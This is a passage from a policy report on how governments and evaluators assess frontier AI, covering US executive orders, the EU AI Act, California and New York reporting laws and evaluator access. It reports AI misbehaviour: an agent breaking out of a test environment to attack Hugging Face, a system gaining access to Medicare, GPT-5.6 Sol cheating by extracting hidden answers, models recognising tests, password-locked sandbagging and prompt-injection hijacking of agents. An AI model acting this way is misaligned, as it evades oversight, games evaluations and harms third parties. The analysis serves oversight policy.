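The Institute publishes separate reports on specific models. In November 2024, it and its US counterpart released joint test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December by results for OpenAI's o1. These reports are the closest the Institute comes to ad hoc reporting, but a company's plan to release a model usually prompts them, and the company has to agree to the testing.

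Tests triggered by a model's release can miss later changes. Developers give models scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or break a problem into steps. The Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised the average success rate on a set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent. A model that seemed safe at release could therefore become more dangerous without a new release to trigger another test.

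Later events could also overturn one of the trends report's findings. In December 2025 the Institute had no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to copy themselves or to underperform on purpose in tests. The following summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, some only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Breaking out of a test is different from self-replication, so the finding may still be correct, but anyone relying on the report after such an incident would want to know whether the Institute had re-examined the finding.

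No law sets a date for the next edition. By December 2026 the newest models in the first edition were 14 months old. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would by then have been about eight times the report's figure. Newer reports on single models can supply more recent figures, but readers must work out how these affect the overall trend.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

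The United States came closest to a regular government report on model testing under President Biden. In October 2024 he signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. As usually summarised, it asked the US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, to report to the president at least once a year on its tests of frontier models. The report was for the president, so the public might never have seen it.

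On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum does not provide for regular reports on model testing.

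NSPM-11 is mostly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use more AI. It also requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. This information ranges from chips and data centres to how other governments use and regulate AI. The secretary of state must plan how to share the findings with allies.

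The memorandum sets no interval for this analysis, although it requires the Pentagon to review its directive on autonomous weapons every year and agency heads to review their guidance on AI just as often. The Director could report on foreign AI in the Annual Threat Assessment, but the law does not require that assessment to cover it.

The restriction to foreign AI also leaves out most of the leading models, because American companies make them. A criminal or a hostile government could use an American model, or steal one. An official who read only about foreign AI would have the same problem as the senators in 1990 who read about Iraq's army without a comparison to the American army.

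### Executive Order 14409

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order deals with the cyber capabilities of AI models, including American ones. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring these capabilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

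The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several other officials first. NIST, the parent agency of the civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

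Crossing the order's numerical threshold leads to a designation, and the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the order does not require a report when the threshold is crossed, a summary for Congress or the public, or a regular review of how the threats have changed. Officials could still write such reports on their own initiative, and may be doing so in secret.

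There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published threshold could help thieves choose which models to steal, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it, much as Iran can stop enriching uranium at exactly 60 per cent. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or how many models it has assessed. Its staffing and budget are also classified.

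The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model unless its cyber capabilities also met the threshold.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Under the order, the civilian centre, now called CAISSI, has a broader mandate than the NSA because it is not limited to cyber capabilities. It published some of its results under its earlier name, CAISI. In September 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models.

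The centre later stopped publishing its assessments, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. It had not resumed publishing them by early November, according to ABC News, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

The centre may have been struggling to do the work because its $10 million budget is small and it has lost staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Officials may also have decided to keep the findings secret, for security or because the findings were unwelcome. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

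Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Supporters think closer ties to the president could give a small office more influence, and perhaps more money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

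An assessor can work close to ministers and still be reliable. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, for example, includes senior policy officials. The critics' case is stronger here because the centre has also stopped publishing its results, so outsiders can't compare them with the companies' own figures or with later events. Under an informal arrangement, there may also be no written rule on what the White House can change. The bill that a House committee advanced in June would give the centre a legal basis, but it would protect the centre's findings only if the law also specifies who controls them.

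For the moment, the centre has no public cadence or trigger, and only officials and the companies it tests can see its findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump asked it to coordinate the government's work on AI, keep the country ahead of its rivals, and protect Americans' interests.

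Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, Michael leads the Pentagon's technology work, and Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also names Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. The force has no large testing staff of its own, so it will have to rely on other agencies, outside advisers and the companies.

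The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. But the force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, and Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started the 120 days, which would make the report due on 12 February.

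The next Annual Threat Assessment is also due on 1 February, and Clayton is responsible for both reports. He could use the same evidence in each, but his office has lost many of its staff and will have to finish two major reports at about the same time.

At the first meeting, the force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to carry out a separate study of AI risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead the study, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to design a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. The force discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

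The force met again on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting incidents. On 3 December, members of the force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. The first results will therefore probably come too late to help the force much with its own report.

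At the December meeting, officials also gave something close to an ad hoc judgement. They repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the methods that keep data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A short reassurance like this can stop a panic, and it may be right, but it leaves open how likely a narrower or later threat is and what new evidence would change the government's view.

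Clayton has had mostly positive reviews in Washington, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Some Democrats are less impressed with the force itself. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce any real protections.

Trahan's point about permanence is serious. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House said the task force was established for 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the task force will disband as a commission of inquiry does, leaving nobody to check its judgements a year later.

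Clayton's two jobs may also conflict. As Director of National Intelligence, he is supposed to tell the president what is happening, even when it doesn't suit the administration. But he also chairs the task force, so he helps run the policy and wants it to succeed. He told The Wall Street Journal that the group's purpose was to keep the country ahead and put Americans' interests first, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. If the report finds that voluntary controls are working, readers will have reason to ask whether the assessment was independent.

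Still, Clayton's position has the advantage of letting him combine secret intelligence on foreign AI with what American companies report, which few other officials could do. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had already wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

The force also brings assessors together with people who can punish the companies. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since announced its own AI task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Companies may be slower to disclose problems voluntarily if they expect the information to reach a prosecutor.

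### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union has a clearer legal trigger than the United States. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models. Models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU, face extra duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance with these rules. It had more than 125 staff by 2025, only some of whom work on the safety of frontier models.

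A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

The second ground is useful because the Act's main threshold is crude. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Developers may find ways to build an equally capable model with less computation. The threshold would miss such a model, but an alert lets the panel bring it to the Commission's attention.

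An alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company. The Commission can then inform the board of national representatives, ask the company for documents, evaluate the model, and eventually require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. Its enforcement powers for these models took effect on 2 August 2026, so an earlier alert would have had much less force.

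The panel can issue an alert on a lower standard than Kent set for reopening an estimate. It needs only a reason to suspect a risk, and its members do not have to admit that they were wrong. The Commission then decides whether to act, but the article sets no deadline for that decision. An alert could go unanswered for months, much as the IAEA's Board waited almost fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council.

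No qualified alert appears to have become public by December 2026. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could have sent one in confidence. The article also does not require the panel to record any decision against sending one.

The Act also does not require the Office or the panel to publish a regular assessment of frontier AI, so an alert may have to include its own baseline. Alerts are intended for the Office and the Commission, and the public may learn of one only if those bodies act.

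### The International AI Safety Report and its updates

Governments agreed to set up the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, but independent experts write it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group of about 100 experts, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD have nominated advisers. The secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute. The experts review published research on capabilities, risks and safeguards for policymakers, and do not test models themselves.

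The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris. It showed how quickly a report on AI can go out of date. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on tests of some difficult problems. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about these results at the front. He could add this small ad hoc report because the main text had not yet been published.

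By autumn 2025 the experts had decided that a yearly report was too slow, so they began publishing shorter "key updates" between full editions. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. The next full edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

The two updates shortened the wait less than they could have because they were unevenly spaced. Readers waited eight and a half months for the first update, then received the second update and the next full edition within the next four months. The full editions were 370 days apart, so evenly spaced updates would have left gaps of about four months. The updates also covered different subjects, so readers did not get two updates on capabilities in the same year.

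The short updates resemble the US agencies' memorandums to holders, and they are still a good model for a body that cannot rewrite everything each quarter. But the experts chose when to publish, and no fixed trigger or rule required them to issue an update.

The experts also depend on what others publish. When a government testing office withholds its findings, the experts have less independent evidence and must rely more on what companies report about their own models.

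### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Like Bengio's group, they summarise existing research and do not test models.

The panel must write one summary report a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The report should be relevant to policy but must not tell governments what to do. The panel's co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The panel has no trigger for an urgent report, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

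The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but the panel answers to a much wider group of governments. All 193 UN members, including many that had no part in Bengio's report, can question its co-chairs. This should make the panel's findings more acceptable to countries that distrust a report with a British secretariat. It will also probably make the panel slower, because so many governments want a say.

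### Which bodies have both tracks

Only the British institute and Bengio's group publish both broad assessments and shorter reports in between. Neither has a rule requiring it to report important changes. The EU has such a rule, at least on paper, but it has no scheduled assessment for those reports to update.

The US intelligence agencies already have both tracks, but no law or order requires them to use either for frontier AI.

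| Body | Scheduled assessment | Reports outside the schedule | Both tracks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Trends report, first edition December 2025, no legal deadline | Reports on single models, usually around a release | Partly |
| CAISSI | None | Published evaluations until it stopped in 2026 | No |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | None required | Designation of covered frontier models, no public report required | No |
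| US Director of National Intelligence | Annual Threat Assessment, which need not cover AI | Special estimates on request | Yes, but neither is specific to AI |
| Super Intelligence Force | One report, due in February 2027 | Occasional statements after meetings | No |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | None required | Qualified alerts, none known to the public | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Roughly yearly | Key updates, with no fixed trigger | Partly |
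| UN scientific panel | Yearly | None, though its co-chairs can update the General Assembly | No |

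## What AI evaluators are allowed to see

Most bodies that test frontier AI can examine only what a developer agrees to show them. Some testers use the same website as the public. Others receive an unreleased model with its safety features switched off, and a few learn about incidents inside the company. The type of access determines what testers can conclude.

### Kinds of access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Its reasoning traces are the text it writes while working through a problem.

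| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | What it could do without safeguards |
| Model before release | Whether it is dangerous, while the developer can still delay it | Effects of later changes and new tools |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | What it could do for a thief, or for a user who defeats the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
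| Reasoning traces | Signs that it cheated or noticed the test | Reasoning it does not write down |
| Weights | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities | How people use the model |
| Models used only inside the company | What the newest systems can do before the public sees them | What they have already done at work |
| Training and incident records | Whether the model has misbehaved, and whether training might have taught it to hide this | Anything the company did not notice or record |

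Testers who use the public interface don't need the developer's permission. In spring 2026, congressional investigators from the GAO covertly tested four popular AI platforms, so the companies could not prepare. The investigators got past each platform's safeguards in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). But the GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the platforms.

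When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester using the public version cannot tell whether the model could have helped. The tester can find out by using a version without safeguards, but also needs the public version to judge the product people will use.

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can find abilities that no prompt brings out. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability, even without the password.

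### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

A test result is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task fairly can do that task, but one that fails may have failed because the testers wrote a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early.

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is

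(1 − p)^n

If testers see 30 failures and no successes, they can rule out success rates above about 9.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But a model with a 9.5 per cent success rate would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A criminal with more patience or computing power could therefore get a result that the testers never saw. With 300 failures and no successes, the testers could rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

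In January 2025 the American centre, now CAISI, measured how extra effort by evaluators affects their results. Its staff tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents had to read, such as emails. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, and the best new one worked 81 per cent. In another comparison, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. An evaluator with only enough time for the old attacks would have thought the agents much safer than they were.

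Many models also do better when they have the computing budget to write longer reasoning or try several solutions, so an evaluator should report the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget next to each score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model could probably score higher with a larger one.

Other errors overstate what a model can do. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may exploit a mistake in the test. Test tasks can also be easier than real ones, so a high score does not always mean the model could cause the harm in practice.

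### When a model recognises a test

Needham and colleagues (2025) asked several models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 92 per cent.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test by suppressing internal patterns associated with that recognition. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. The researchers could do this only because they had access to the model's weights.

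Reasoning traces can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, but they become less reliable if the developer trains the model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning. The model might then keep its plans but stop writing them down. Evaluators who rely on traces therefore need to know how the developer used them in training.

### What cheating did to one measurement

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, had unusually broad access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

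METR wanted to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time, known as its time horizon. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
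|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tests' reliable range |

The longest figure is about 24 times the shortest. At the 4.7-month doubling time that the British institute measured for cyber tasks, a 24-fold increase would take about 21 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the longest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

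METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if officials want to know how much engineering work a model can do as instructed. But someone worried about hacking might be more interested in a model that cheats by finding hidden code than in one that follows the rules and fails. One score can't measure both abilities, so evaluators should publish results with cheating counted as failure and as success, and describe the cheating.

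METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the general trend and, despite its deep access, partly on scores supplied by OpenAI.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company might also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that tests before release cannot settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

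A weakness of this argument is that both good and bad behaviour become grounds for concern. The Air Force reasoned similarly in 1961 when it assumed that Soviet missiles it couldn't find were hidden. METR's version is easier to check, because a company could, for instance, plant known examples of misbehaviour in its internal records and let outsiders measure how many its monitoring system catches.

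METR's public report also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review covered only confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. A METR evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had the same review requirement. METR warned readers not to treat the work on GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight. The IAEA, by contrast, does not need Iran's approval to report that it cannot find Iran's uranium.

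Few evaluators have published results for the same model at different levels of access. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without guardrails, but its report does not give separate scores for the two versions. Such comparisons would help a government decide which kinds of access are worth negotiating for.

### What the US government can test

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements built on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release, which can take place in classified settings. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies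 can take part. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

The announcement describes good access, but it mentions no minimum testing time and no right to see reasoning traces, training records or incident reports. The public also learns little from the results. That June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If those reports were right, a lack of staff was not the main reason for its silence.

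Executive Order 14409 separately provides for up to 30 days of voluntary early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. An unsigned draft had proposed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how the government may use the models.

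The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework containing these terms, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether testers would see reasoning traces or could keep testing after the 30 days.

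Some critics think the order already gives the NSA too much power. Breaking Defense (2026) reported an objection from Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the secret test behind the "covered frontier model" label. The label does not create a licence requirement, but it could affect a company's customers and partners. The NSA could let a developer see its own results and point out factual errors without revealing the threshold or the test questions.

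In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." His remark did not show that the agency already had such access or that companies had started submitting unreleased models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access might mean using a model through the company's own service, running it on government computers, or receiving it for security testing of classified networks. An agency can use a model every day without learning much about how the model was trained or the limits of its abilities.

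That month the White House also told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The government can test these models after release without asking permission. But they cannot be recalled by then, so testing them before release would be especially useful.

Evaluators can also lose access if a company stops cooperating or a separate policy dispute gets in the way. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 while the company and the administration disagreed over export controls. If this happened during a series of tests, Kosiba's agency could not maintain anything like the inspectors' continuity of knowledge.

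The European Commission has a stronger legal position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. This access can be through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and the developer can be fined for refusing. The Commission normally needs a specific reason to start such an evaluation, so this power does not guarantee regular testing of every frontier model.

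### Records that developers must send

Testing agreements mostly cover what a model can do. Laws in California and New York also require developers to report how they assess risks and what has gone wrong.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

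They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer gives the office in writing, according to Mayer Brown (2025). This is one of the few rules that cover models before the public can use them. But the office receives only a summary of what the developer chose to examine, not the model or the underlying evidence, and the developer can propose a slower schedule.

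Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the office's reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. An assessor could use this to start a review, but to decide whether an earlier judgement still held, they would need far more, such as the model's version, its instructions and a record of its actions.

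Before passing the bill, lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on the incidents, but it can include only anonymised and combined information, according to a California Legislature analysis. Readers might therefore learn that incidents are increasing without learning which models were involved.

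Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. The group is right that a report does not make a model safer, but regular reports would give a standing assessment body information it now has to request as a favour.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same kinds of published framework and model report as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But developers will have to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The incident reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and, according to IRMI, must include the same four pieces of information that California requires.

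The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules for updates. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined to. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, by the time they put the model on the market.

The company must update this report when it has reason to believe that a change has materially weakened that explanation. Examples include new tools that make the model more capable, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were unreliable. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its uses have not changed. The company should send each update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. The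 code therefore combines a fixed interval with a trigger, but the company decides whether a change is significant enough to require an update.

| Rules | Regular reports | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | With each new model; internal-use summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | With each new model | 72 hours |
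| EU code of practice | With each new model; updates at least every six months for the most capable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The Medicare notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September.

The government therefore learned of the access between 72 and 101 days after it happened. OpenAI knew for between 10 and 40 of those days. If the access and OpenAI's discovery of it both happened in the middle of the month, OpenAI took about two months to find out and then almost four weeks to tell the government.

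A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the second delay. New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would both have passed before 10 September. California's 15-day deadline would also have passed, unless OpenAI learned of the access after 25 August.

But none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. The New York law was not yet in force, and the other rules require reports to officials in California and Brussels. California's definition of a critical safety incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so access to a health insurance system might not count. A company could meet every deadline in the table without the owner of the affected system learning of the incident.

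OpenAI may have wanted to establish the facts before contacting a government, and a mistaken report could have caused needless alarm. The EU code deals with this problem by asking for an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. OpenAI could have told Australia in a similar first notice that the facts were uncertain, and still given officials time to preserve logs and look for a weakness that others might exploit.

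The time before discovery is harder to reduce. Companies would need to monitor what their agents do outside the company and keep the records long enough for someone to search them. Outside evaluators could test their monitoring by running harmless simulated intrusions and measuring how long companies take to notice.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that outside testing makes theft more likely. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives a thief another target, and a stolen model without safeguards would be particularly dangerous.

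This is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to many small offices, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because testers can run a model on the company's computers. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, including the version without guardrails. Researchers who need to examine or retrain the weights could work at the company's site under supervision. The testing environment must also be secure, since an OpenAI agent broke out of one and attacked Hugging Face that summer.

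Trade secrets are a harder problem. Training records reveal methods that were expensive to develop, and competitors can use raw reasoning traces to train their own models. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to share technical details in confidence and check the evaluator's report for accidental disclosures. An agreement could limit this check to a list of protected facts, set a deadline for it, and guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions about risk.

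Technical methods may also help. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods can let a tester run secret questions on a model without the company seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights. The company then can't train on the questions. But a system that returned only scores would have hidden the cheating that made METR's results so uncertain. Some evaluators would therefore still have to read the transcripts.

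Developers also object to delay, which costs them sales and may let a competitor release first. If frontier capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and 55 per cent in 90. A long review could therefore mean that a model is no longer among the best when it is released.

A review as short as 30 calendar days also leaves almost no time to repeat a surprising test or investigate suspected cheating. It contains about 21 working days, and the EU code treats 20 as enough for most evaluations. Evaluators could save time by building their tests on an earlier version while the developer finishes the model, then repeating the most important ones on the final version. They could continue the slower work after release if the agreement lets them keep their access and requires the developer to respond to their findings.

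## Designing a standing assessment of frontier AI

Most proposals for improving the assessment of frontier AI concern who should do the testing and who should see the results. They cover in less detail how often assessors should report and what should prompt an extra report.

### Proposals from outside government

Academic proposals for government monitoring of AI are older than any of the testing institutes. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems and their effects, because traditional rule-making cannot keep up with the technology. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he had a commercial interest in how governments would do this. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an early-warning system in which anyone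 who discovers a dangerous capability reports it to a government coordinator, which passes the report to agencies that can prepare a defence. The two ideas roughly correspond to scheduled and ad hoc reporting.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies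 would still make the final decision.

The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. A centre that wanted to keep its contract might hesitate to say that the NSA had set its threshold badly. It would be freer to say so if the law required it to send its findings to Congress as well.

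Other critics care more about who sees the results. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. She accepts that a secret test makes it harder for adversaries to learn which attacks the government can detect, but points out that when the government evaluates drugs or vehicles, it publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that outsiders can eventually review. The NSA could provide some of this openness without revealing its threshold, for example by publishing how many models it had tested and how many had met it.

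In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz want Congress to pay more attention to how security agencies use AI. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, asks lawmakers to put NSPM-11's main safeguards into law and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warns that accountability rules work only if the people enforcing them respect checks on their own power.

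### The intelligence bills for 2027

Every year the congressional intelligence committees write a bill that authorises the agencies' spending and sets many of their reporting duties. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has 11 sections on AI. These are the duties most relevant to assessment:

| Section | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | Report on a pilot programme that shares threat intelligence with AI developers | Once, at least 90 days before the three-year pilot ends |
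| 705 | Classified report on new ways the intelligence agencies may use AI themselves | Within 90 days of enactment, then every 180 days until October 2032 |
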